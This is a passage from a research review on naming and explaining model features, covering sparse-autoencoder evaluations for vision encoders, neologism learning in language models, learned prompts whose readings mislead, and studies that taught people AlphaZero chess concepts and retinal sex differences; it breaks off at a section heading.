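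Sentences were no more accurate for SigLIP 2 than for DINOv3, although SigLIP 2 learned from captions, which could make its features easier to describe. The gap between sentences and strongly activating pictures was smaller for SigLIP 2 on birds and cars, at 1.2 points on NABirds, 4.0 on CUB and 4.1 on cars. On NABirds, accuracy with sentences fell from 62.8% for DINOv3 to 59.8% for SigLIP 2, and the gap shrank because accuracy with pictures fell further, from 66.3% to 61.0%. The two encoders also had different SAEs and slightly different rules for selecting pairs.

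Neither encoder was connected to a language model in these tests, so the results concern what GPT-5.6-Terra could put into a sentence. They can't show which distinctions the language side of a VLM would fail to represent.

### Predicting activations from captions

For Chiaburu and colleagues' autointerpretability score, a language model explains a feature and predicts its activations using only captions, not pictures. LLaVA 1.5 writes a caption for each square of a 4×4 grid, describing its texture, shapes and colours.

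The captions contain useful information. For one SAE, the average score was 0.35 with the correct captions and −0.01 after Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them. But the explanations were mostly generic terms. Replacing the 12-billion-parameter language model with a 26-billion-parameter one didn't help, which would make sense if the captions were the limiting factor.

They also ran a user study with two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five images with the activations marked on the squares, described the pattern, and estimated the activations in ten other images. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. Across 14 images, the participants' accuracy correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

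This result modestly supports the score. Each point in the correlation is an image, so the result means that images hard for people tended to be hard for the model. With only two features, the study can't show that the score ranks features by how easily people can describe them. Both features also have everyday names. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded the five people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, and these people may have been the ones who struggled to find words.

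The language model, given only captions, scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, while the participants, who saw the images, averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Captions can therefore be enough when a common word fits the feature. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, because the judges differed as well as the explanations.

### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with six other measures across 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and dataset. The other measures included how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how few features are active at once, and how similar the dictionary's directions are. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected.

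The most interesting disagreement is with the monosemanticity score, which is meant to measure whether a feature responds to one kind of image. It uses pictures instead of descriptions, and Chiaburu and colleagues calculate it as

score = average over all pairs of images of (activation on i × activation on j × similarity of i and j)

This score showed no clear relation to the caption-based one. That may be partly because the formula also gives lower scores to rarer features. If a feature fires fully on one image in a hundred, and all those images are identical, its score is still only about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The mismatch therefore does not by itself show that features with consistent images often lack a good description.

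The comparison also uses averages for whole SAEs, which can't reveal individual features that people can recognise from pictures but cannot predict from any description. Researchers would need to find such features to study missing words.

### Starting from human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, work in the opposite direction, starting with properties that people have already labelled in images and then looking for matching SAE features. CUB has labels for 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object.

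They treat a feature as simply on or off in each image and measure the match with

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the feature's activating images that have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly and a feature fires on 60 of them and on no others. P is 1, R is 0.6 and F₁ is 0.75. If a second feature fires on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 10 images without a striped belly, counting images that activate either feature gives a P and R of 0.9, so F₁ rises to 0.9.

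Klotz and colleagues found that small groups of features consistently matched attributes better than single features did. For example, one feature might respond to stripes and another to the belly region. A researcher who examines either feature alone may struggle to label it because the familiar concept is spread over both.

A match can still be accidental. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one picture lacks an object. If a solid breast becomes spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off:

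score = average change in the added attribute's features − average change in the removed attribute's features

This test can show when a label is slightly wrong. For example, a feature matched to "sports ball" responded most to tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball. If the feature detects tennis in general, it should still respond to a tennis picture after the ball is removed.

The score fell almost to zero when Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE or random activations. The average monosemanticity score barely changed in these conditions, which is another reason not to rely on it. With larger dictionaries, the match with annotations often improved while the response to edited images got worse. Choosing an SAE by its match with a list of words can therefore favour features that merely occur alongside those words.

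Linear probes on the encoder's vectors recovered the attributes much better than the SAE features did. So a property can have a name and be present in the encoder's vectors even when no SAE feature matches it well.

The method can only match features to concepts that someone has annotated, so it cannot discover missing words. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched features represent low-level or background properties, but leave the question open. An unmatched feature might have an ordinary name that isn't among the 312 attributes.

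### A fairer contest

A fair comparison would use the same evidence for the written and pictorial explanations, as Gu and colleagues did in their smaller experiment. It would also use several writers and allow descriptions to range from a phrase to a paragraph. For bird features, one of the writers should be an ornithologist. Researchers should choose the best description using one set of images and test it on another, because its score on the first set could be partly luck.

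People should judge at least some of the pairs, because a model may have trouble comparing things it can't name. In a further condition, judges could see the sentence and the pictures together. If they do no better than with the pictures alone, the sentence adds nothing they couldn't already see.

The most important addition would be a control group of features with known names. Klotz and colleagues' edited images could help identify these because they show which features respond when a named attribute changes. Judges would receive the correct name in one condition and pictures in the other. Even for these features, judges might do, say, 5 points better with pictures, because pictures convey exact shades and shapes that the name leaves out. A 5-point gap for other features would then not be evidence that they lack names, and only a larger gap would need explaining.

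The test should also check whether an explanation distinguishes the feature from those most similar to it. Researchers could give judges a description or set of pictures made for a similar feature, such as one that tracks a pattern's density instead of its presence. If judges do just as well with the wrong explanation, the right one isn't specific enough. Researchers would first need to retrain the SAE to check that its features reappear.

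If any description works as well as the pictures, words can convey what people need to recognise the feature. If people succeed with the pictures but fail with every description, a lack of words is a plausible explanation, though a better description could still turn up. If they fail with the pictures too, the comparison can't show whether the cause is a lack of words, poor evidence or an unhelpful feature. This would be common in Gu and colleagues' test, where the judge was right on 74.8% of the NABirds pairs even with all the pictures. A judge who knew the answer to half the pairs and guessed the rest would be expected to score about the same.

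## Teaching models new words

If no existing description fits a feature, researchers can add a word to the model's vocabulary and teach the model the word's meaning from examples. They add one embedding vector for the word, freeze all the model's other weights, and adjust the vector until prompts containing the word produce the desired output. The model still behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

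A learned word is the kind of short name that Hewitt and colleagues think researchers need. But it may explain nothing, because a model can respond correctly to a word that no person understands.

### Words learned from pictures

An early version of the method comes from image generation. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, taught a text-to-image model new words from three to five pictures of an object, such as one particular mug. Their method, textual inversion, puts the new word into neutral prompts such as "A photo of X" and searches for the embedding v that minimises

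average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, prompt with v)‖²

Here z is a compressed picture of the mug with random noise ε added, the time step t sets the amount of noise, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of ε. The estimate improves when the prompt contains information about the picture, so v comes to encode the mug's appearance. Learning one word took about two hours.

Gal and colleagues compared these words with human descriptions. Annotators saw four pictures of an object and described it in at most 12 or at most 30 words, so that an artist could recreate it. Pictures generated from the descriptions looked less like the object than those generated from the learned word, both in a user study and by CLIP similarity. The descriptions usually covered the main features but missed details such as the colour pattern on a teapot.

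The objects may still have been possible to describe. Thirty words is a tight limit, and Gal and colleagues suspect that the generator ignores parts of long prompts. A human artist might have made better use of the same descriptions.

The learned words also lost information. They captured an object's general character better than its precise shape, and the model failed to place two learned objects side by side. Embeddings close to those of existing words combined well with the rest of the prompt but missed details of the object. Embeddings further away reproduced the object better, but the other words in the prompt had much less effect on the picture.

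The training task determines what a word captures. *This is my unicorn, Fluffy* (Cohen, Gal and colleagues, 2022) added words to a frozen VLM so that people could search for their own belongings with ordinary sentences. When Gal and colleagues generated pictures from words learned with this method, the pictures often included the requested beach or moon but did not reproduce the object accurately. They explain that a word trained to tell objects apart needs only enough information to do that. The word for a mug, for example, might only need to encode that the mug is black and white with symbols that look like text.

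Later work extended learned words to VLMs that answer questions. According to *Gate-and-Merge* (2026), personalising a VLM aims for a compact representation of a user's concept that lets the model recognise, describe and answer questions about it in new images. *Yo'LLaVA* (2024) learns several tokens for each subject and asks the model to explain each token. With 16 tokens for a pet dog, many explanations repeated that it was a dog, but each also seemed to add details missing from the others.

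*Personalized Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) instead uses a small network to turn a reference picture of a person into 16 tokens. These tokens represented features including hair colour, glasses, shirt colour and facial expression. Shirt colour and expression are details of the particular picture, so the tokens mix them with features of the person. A user who sees only the person's name cannot tell that the tokens include both.

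More tokens aren't always better. *Bring My Cup!* (2025) reports that long sequences of learned tokens made PaliGemma, a small VLM, give unstable answers because such prompts differed too much from its training data. *MC-LLaVA* (2024), which handles several subjects at once, adds a training term that ties each new word to the right region of the image.

Two other approaches don't use a learned embedding. *Ego* (Seifi, Gardier and colleagues, 2026) stores the visual tokens that best represent an object as a memory of it, in effect keeping an example. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts VLMs to invent words for recurring shapes and write a definition for each word. These words make descriptions shorter, but because they are defined using existing vocabulary, they can't express anything that a longer description couldn't.

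### Neologism learning

Hewitt and colleagues applied the idea to language models and called it neologism learning. It resembles soft prompting, an older technique that adds learned vectors to the start of every input. A neologism instead appears inside ordinary sentences, and the user decides when to use it.

The training data consist of prompts that contain the new word, each with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, set out a loss that can be written as

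loss = −log σ(β(a − b)) − log σ(βa)

The value a is the increase in the log probability of the wanted response compared with the original model, and b is the same quantity for the unwanted response. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards a larger difference between the two responses. The second ensures that the wanted response becomes more probable, since the difference could also grow if both became less probable. Only changes to the new embedding can affect a and b.

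Hewitt and colleagues first taught Gemma, a Google language model, a new word to replace "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words". On the test questions, none of Gemma's responses met the length limits when the requests used "ensure", but many did when the requests used the new word.

Another word stood for diversity. Its training examples were requests for another response to the same question. A stronger model saw the earlier responses and wrote a different one as the answer. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 attempts. The word made its guesses much more varied.

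Length and diversity already have names, so these experiments show that new words can improve control over a model, but not that they can fill a gap in the vocabulary. A third word came closer to a machine concept. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for a response that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave a tiramisu recipe in effusive language. When the prompt said "extremely not", it refused to give a recipe, although the training had never included "not". Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores. The effect on scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

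*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether several learned words could work together. The researchers trained words for short answers, for answers containing more numbers, and for answers that Google's Gemini model considered more probable than a reference answer. The word for the last property, which no everyday word describes, succeeded in 67% of cases, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, examples worked better, succeeding in 92% of cases compared with 74% for the learned word. When a prompt asked for all three properties, the combined score was 0.48 with learned words and 0.39 with examples.

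These words had been trained together. Park and colleagues trained two words separately on Mistral 7B, one for short answers and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each method closed:

| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word alone | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary instructions | 94.8% | 85.7% |
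| Both learned words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

Ordinary instructions worked about as well as the learned word for short answers and better for children's answers, as one might expect for concepts that are easy to describe. When both words were used together, the children's word lost most of its effect. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) addresses this problem by training an additional token that means "and". It reports that this token also works for behaviours and combinations not used to train it.

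All these neologism experiments used text alone. In their second study, Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, which can also process images, but they trained and tested the new words only on written questions and answers. They also prevented the model from producing the new words. To label a visual feature, a VLM would have to produce the right word when given an image.

### Asking what a word means

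Hewitt and colleagues found that a model can sometimes describe a word it has learned, even though the training contains no definitions. They call this self-verbalisation. After training a word on incorrect answers, they asked Gemma to describe such answers, and it replied that they showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A fluent description could be invented, so they check it with a plug-in test. They replace the learned word in the prompt with the description and measure whether the model behaves in the same way. The score is

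share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (training score − original score)

If the model normally writes 43 sentences and the training examples average 1, a description that brings the model down to 22 closes half the gap.

Hewitt and colleagues tested two kinds of description. For the longer kind, Gemma answered a questionnaire about the word, and Gemini summarised the answers as an instruction. For the shorter kind, Gemma listed synonyms for the word. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each kind closed on 100 new questions.

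| Concept | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

On average, the long descriptions closed 83% of the gap and the learned words closed 92%. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained useful information about most of the words.

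But a description can pass the plug-in test without matching the word's meaning. For wrong answers, Gemini's summary was an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or string of characters, include misspellings, or refuse to engage. The resulting answers scored as more incorrect than the training examples, which explains the 127%. The score measures only wrongness, so it doesn't distinguish a confident false statement from a string of random letters.

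Gemma gave "lack" as one of the synonyms for its single-sentence word. When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently but seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader.

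"Lack" may not be entirely alien, since a "lack answer" could suggest one with something missing. But it is still a poor explanation for people, who would hardly guess that a "lack answer" means a short one. The plug-in test measures how a description affects a model, so a description intended for people also needs to be tested on human readers.

Some synonyms probably reflect the embedding a new word started from rather than the meaning it learned. Hewitt and colleagues initialized the word for frequent use of "like" with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Training the same word from several starting points would show which synonyms persist.

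Park and colleagues found that Mistral sometimes answered questions about the children's word with invented words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these were attempts to produce the learned word itself, which the model had never output in training. "Poornessily" is therefore weak evidence that the model had coined a name for a concept.

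### Reading the nearest words

Instead of asking the model, a researcher could look up the existing words whose embeddings are closest to the learned one. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) show in *Prompt Waywardness* that this can be badly misleading. They studied learned prompts of several vectors in GPT-2, a text-only model, and read each vector as the existing token with which it had the highest inner product.

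They deliberately trained prompts that would perform one task but read as a text about something else. The objective was

task loss + γ × distance from the embeddings of the chosen text

where γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards the text. The 62 texts included instructions for other tasks, random sentences and a piece of computer code. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, yet it read as an instruction to write down the conclusion that follows from two facts. On four of the five tasks, the readings matched the chosen texts at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than 2% relative to an unrestricted prompt of the same length. Prompts trained to read as a true description of their task did no better than those with irrelevant readings.

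As with the vocabulary readouts, very different vectors can have the same nearest word. The model receives all the coordinates of each vector, so it can respond to these vectors completely differently.

The experiment shows that misleading readings exist, but it does not measure how often ordinary training produces them. Imposing a false reading was also much harder on prompts of only four tokens, where the match was below 60%, so the result applies less directly to a single learned word than to systems like Yo'LLaVA that use 16 tokens. Khashabi and colleagues did not test self-descriptions, which depend on how the whole model processes the word. Their results are still a good reason to test any reading of a learned word before trusting it.

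### Naming the squiggles

Shahgir and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on names for visual shapes. Qwen3VL-2B matched unnamed squiggles correctly 29.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned it and Gemma3-4B to learn a name for each squiggle and tested the matching again. The neologism studies instead added one embedding to a frozen model.

The names came from three sets: ordinary words such as "cup" and "brick", human names such as "John" and "Mary", and random strings such as "0QK2Z2". In training, each question used a single image with at most two shapes. The model had to name a shape, confirm or reject a name, choose a name from a list, or say which of two shapes had a given name. Training never included the final test's task, which was to match shapes between two images. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

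| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary words | 86.0 | 50.5 |

All the names helped, but the two models differed on which helped most. The ordinary words are one token each, while the random strings average about 4.7 tokens. Gemma did best with the longest names, whereas Qwen's results are consistent with short names being easier to learn.

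Qwen's written reasoning suggests that it used the names. In one example, it called the reference squiggle a stack of bricks and correctly matched it to another "stack of bricks" among the options. But it also described the reference as "a rectangular block with a roof", a false description that came from the name's ordinary meaning. The training may have encouraged this mistake. In one exercise, the expected description of the shape called John was that the name derives from the Latin "Iohannes".

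The names may not account for the whole improvement, because training also gave the models a lot of practice at telling these particular squiggles apart. Shahgir and colleagues' representation probe became more accurate after training, and in Qwen it improved at every layer. If training had only connected existing activations to names, the activations should have separated the squiggles about as well as before. A useful control would be to train a model on the same images with questions about something else, such as the squiggles' colour or position.

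### Learning to compare without names

Shahgir and colleagues also trained the models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of images with medium-complexity squiggles. Both models then matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. They had learned no names for these shapes, so good performance doesn't require names.

The skill carried over to other shapes. Mazes look nothing like squiggles, so a name learned for one squiggle would be of no use for a maze, yet Qwen's accuracy on mazes rose from 34.2% to 99.4% at one of the simpler sizes and from 24.0% to 62.8% at the largest. On squiggles more than three times as complex as those in training, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 61.4%.

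The 98.7% from comparison training can't be fairly compared with Qwen's 86.0% from training with ordinary words, because comparison training practised the test task itself and the naming exercises deliberately avoided it. The transfer to new shapes is the stronger evidence. Shahgir and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Qwen and found that the top tokens for different squiggles overlapped more after comparison training than after training with ordinary words. This fits their view that the model had learned to compare visual details directly, though a top token captures only a small part of what a model represents.

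The comparison training transferred less well to photographs. Qwen's accuracy at matching strangers' faces rose from 41.1% to 60.4%. Its accuracy on object parts rose by 15.7 points for parts with names but only 5.7 points for parts without names. Names may therefore still matter for photographs even after this training, or the unnamed parts may be harder to tell apart.

Qwen also improved when it had to describe the differences between two computer-generated scenes instead of answering multiple-choice questions. A language model graded its descriptions, and the average score rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model may describe differences better after learning to compare images, even if it learns no new words.

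### What a learned word can hide

A learned word may identify a feature without explaining it. If a VLM uses "brick" for every image that activates a feature, a researcher can use the word to ask about the feature but still doesn't know what the images have in common. Similarly, the word for answers that are more probable under Gemini makes a model produce such answers but doesn't explain what makes them more probable.

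A new word may also mix several properties, especially if it comes from a few similar examples. Suppose the only example is a round, red, striped object. If the word can mean any one of these properties or any combination of them, it has seven possible meanings. Adding a round, red, plain object as a negative example rules out the three meanings that don't include stripes and leaves four. If the word just means "striped", more negative examples can't narrow these down, because an object without stripes fits none of the four. A second positive example that is square, blue and striped would leave only "striped".

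*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. The benchmark is named after the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of an unknown word that fits many interpretations. VLMs have to identify the attributes that define a new concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. Several models struggled even when they were given the correct attributes instead of having to recognise them in the images. Others did much worse when they had to rely on their own predictions. A VLM can therefore learn the wrong meaning by misreading the images or by drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

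Finally, training may create a distinction that the model did not use before. This matters little if the aim is to improve performance, but it means that the new word doesn't explain a feature the model already had. Freezing the weights reduces this risk because the network that processes the images stays the same, but a new embedding can still make the frozen network combine information in a way that it otherwise wouldn't. Fine-tuning is riskier because it may also change the feature that the word was supposed to name.

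### Tests for a learned word

A learned word should predict which new images strongly activate a feature. To test this, researchers could train the word on images that strongly activate the feature and on similar images that don't, then check whether the model applies it correctly to new pairs. The new images should vary in background and other properties that the training images happened to share. As a control, they could train another word on randomly grouped images. The model might memorise the groups, but the word should fail on new images.

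*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gives VLMs an image of an unfamiliar object with a made-up name, then tests whether they still use the name for altered versions of the object. This suggests a finer test for a word meant to name a feature. Researchers could compare the point where the model stops using the word with the point where the feature's activation drops.

The word should also work in new sentences. A VLM that has learned a word for a pattern should be able to say which of two birds has more of it, find a bird without it, and answer questions about a bird that has both the pattern and a red tail. The failures with two learned objects side by side and with two separately trained words show that a word can work in the training prompt but fail in other sentences. New sentences can also show that the model has learned a mixture of "striped" and "red" instead of "striped", if it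 can apply the word to a striped object only when the object is also red.

The most demanding test is whether the word matches the original feature causally. If researchers turn the feature down in an image, the model should stop applying the word, and turning down a similar feature by the same amount should make little difference. If the first change removes the word from 80 of 100 answers and the second removes it from 75, the word depends on both features almost equally and is a poor name for either. Adding the word to a prompt should also change the output in much the same way as turning the feature up. Researchers should run these tests in the original model with its weights frozen.

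None of the studies above runs all of these tests on a word for a visual feature. The neologism studies test words in new questions and combinations, but only in text. Shahgir and colleagues work with images but name whole shapes rather than features inside the model. A word that passed all the tests would be a reliable name for the feature, and researchers could use it to check a written explanation of that feature. They would replace the word with the explanation and see whether the model still sorts new images the same way.

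## Whether people can learn a model's unnamed distinctions

A model that has learned a new word can use it in requests and answers, but the word explains the model to people only if they can learn to apply it too. Researchers have tried to teach people distinctions made by a chess program and by a network that classifies photographs of the eye. Neither system is a VLM, but the experiments give some idea of what people can learn from examples.

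### Chess concepts taught through positions

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In each position it searches possible continuations and picks the line of play it rates highest. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the ideas behind these choices. They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's activations that separates a line AlphaZero prefers from a worse one:

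minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse line. Minimising the sum keeps most coordinates of v at zero. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so in practice the difference has to exceed some margin. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, which makes v more likely to capture a single idea.

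Many of the resulting vectors stood for ideas that players already know, or fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the full version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. The student trained on some example positions and then faced new ones. They compared its progress with that of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and kept a concept only if the student learned it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

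They then checked for novelty by rebuilding each concept vector from two sets of directions, one derived from grandmasters' games and one from AlphaZero's:

novelty = squared error with human directions − squared error with AlphaZero directions

Suppose the concept is (0.6, 0.8) and each set may contribute one direction. The human direction, (1, 0), gives a squared error of 0.64, and AlphaZero's, (0, 1), gives 0.36. The novelty is the difference, 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

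A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may still have a word for it, since players can know an idea and seldom use it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides some separate evidence that strong chess networks depart from human concepts. It examines another network, which plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

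### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first looked for the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations before trying new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

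| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so four examples were not always enough to teach a champion a concept that a neural network could learn.

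The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, all in whole puzzles, so the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.32. Even at 0.32, the average gain would be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so luck is not the most likely explanation.

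It is less clear that the players learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising moves, a grandmaster may just look harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think players at this level are less open to such priming because they look for unusual ideas anyway. The paper describes no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The tests on the neural network did include this comparison, and the concept positions also improved the student's play in random positions, so they may be good training material in general.

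The study could have included a control without recruiting more grandmasters. Since the grandmasters studied different concepts, each could also have solved new puzzles for concepts that only the others had studied. A larger gain on the player's own concepts would have been much stronger evidence that the teaching worked. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

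### A patient's sex in photographs of the retina

Neural networks can tell from a photograph of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, whether a patient is male or female, which ophthalmologists normally can't do. Researchers usually score the networks by AUC, the probability that a network rates a random male eye as more male than a random female eye, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97. Their network had trained on about 1.8 million images, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

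Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated this result (*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, 2020). Other groups then obtained lower but still high scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.93, and their model was right on 78.6% of 252 photographs from another source (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021). Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of eye patients (*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, 2021). The effect is real, but its size depends on the patients and the training data.

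Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), tried to find out how male and female eyes differ and teach the difference to people. They trained a network on about 70% of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of held-out images. Heatmaps showed that the network relied mainly on the blood vessels and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Heatmaps don't show which features of those areas matter, so they also altered photographs to make them appear more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

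From these pictures they wrote down 14 measurable differences, such as the number of branches in the vessels or the brightness of the ring around the optic disc. Nine of the 14 appeared in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine also appeared in another 400. Male eyes had longer vessels with more nodes and branches, greater vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the disc.

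A sharper optic disc was one of the most consistent changes in the altered pictures, but it failed the first check. A check of 100 photographs could miss a real but small difference. Still, someone who had labelled the network's behaviour from the altered pictures alone would probably have included the sharper disc.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images to pick the male eye from pairs of photographs, one male and one female. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither distinguishable from guessing. In about 15 minutes of training, both groups saw a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, and then practised on 50 pairs with feedback. Afterwards both groups were right about 66% of the time, according to *Novel AI model explains retinal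 sex difference* (2024), a news story from the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute.

Choosing the male eye from a pair is the same task the AUC measures, so the scores are roughly comparable. At 66%, people had reached the lower of the small network's two scores, though possibly on different photographs. They still scored far below the networks trained on much more data, which reached 0.93 and 0.97.

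The study had no control group that took the test twice without training. This is a smaller problem than in the chess study, because the test gave no feedback, and practice without feedback is unlikely to raise people's scores from chance to 66%. A bigger problem is that everyone received both the descriptions and the practice pairs. People may have used the descriptions, or they may have picked up a general impression of male eyes from 50 guesses with feedback. Giving the descriptions to one group and the practice pairs to another would show how much the descriptions contributed.

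Expertise mattered little in the retina study, where people with ordinary eyesight needed only 15 minutes to match an ophthalmologist's score. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, recruited world chess champions because they suspected that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts.

The differences that survived were also easy to describe once someone had found them. Ophthalmologists had never needed to tell male from female retinas, so they hadn't noticed a darker ring that ordinary words can describe. Researchers should therefore be slow to conclude that a feature has no verbal description just because experts can't supply one.

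Words may not yet cover everything that the larger networks use. Yamashita and colleagues combined measurements that clinicians already knew, including retinal colour, optic disc shape and vessel paths. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that this combination reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. The gap between 0.78 and 0.97 could come from cues that nobody has described, from differences between the patients, or from how a simple statistical model combines the measurements. Delavari and colleagues add that the study tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of its differences may be false positives.

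### Names that researchers coined

Researchers who study vision networks sometimes find and name a unit that responds to something without an everyday name. Curve detectors already had a name because biologists had found them in the visual cortex of animals. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and Voss (2021) described a less familiar family of units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. These units respond where fine detail meets a smooth area in a particular direction, such as at the edge of a sitter's hair in a portrait with a blurred background. Their name refers to spatial frequency, which is high where brightness changes rapidly from one point to the next.

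The name would be of little use if it only summarised a few striking pictures. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary, reports that Schubert and Voss looked at images generated to activate the units and at natural images that activated them strongly. They also measured tuning curves, which show how a unit's response changes as one property of an artificial image varies. Tuning curves test a name directly, because the researcher builds the image from the definition and checks whether the unit responds. The earlier label "belt", which fitted existing sentences but failed on new ones, would have failed such a test.

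They also examined how the network builds the detectors, and found that the earlier units feeding into them could be grouped into one factor for high frequencies and another for low. The words "high" and "low" in the name therefore each match a part of the mechanism. The name "sentiment neuron" doesn't describe how that unit arrives at its response.

"High-low frequency detector" is a new term made of existing words. A reader who knows what spatial frequency is can work out most of its meaning, and other readers can learn it from one sentence and a picture. People could already describe the property at length but needed a short name for it, and Hewitt and colleagues expect new words to help most in this situation. The property is also easier to learn than AlphaZero's concepts because it is simple and local, as one would expect in a network's early layers.

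### Predicting a response and knowing its cause

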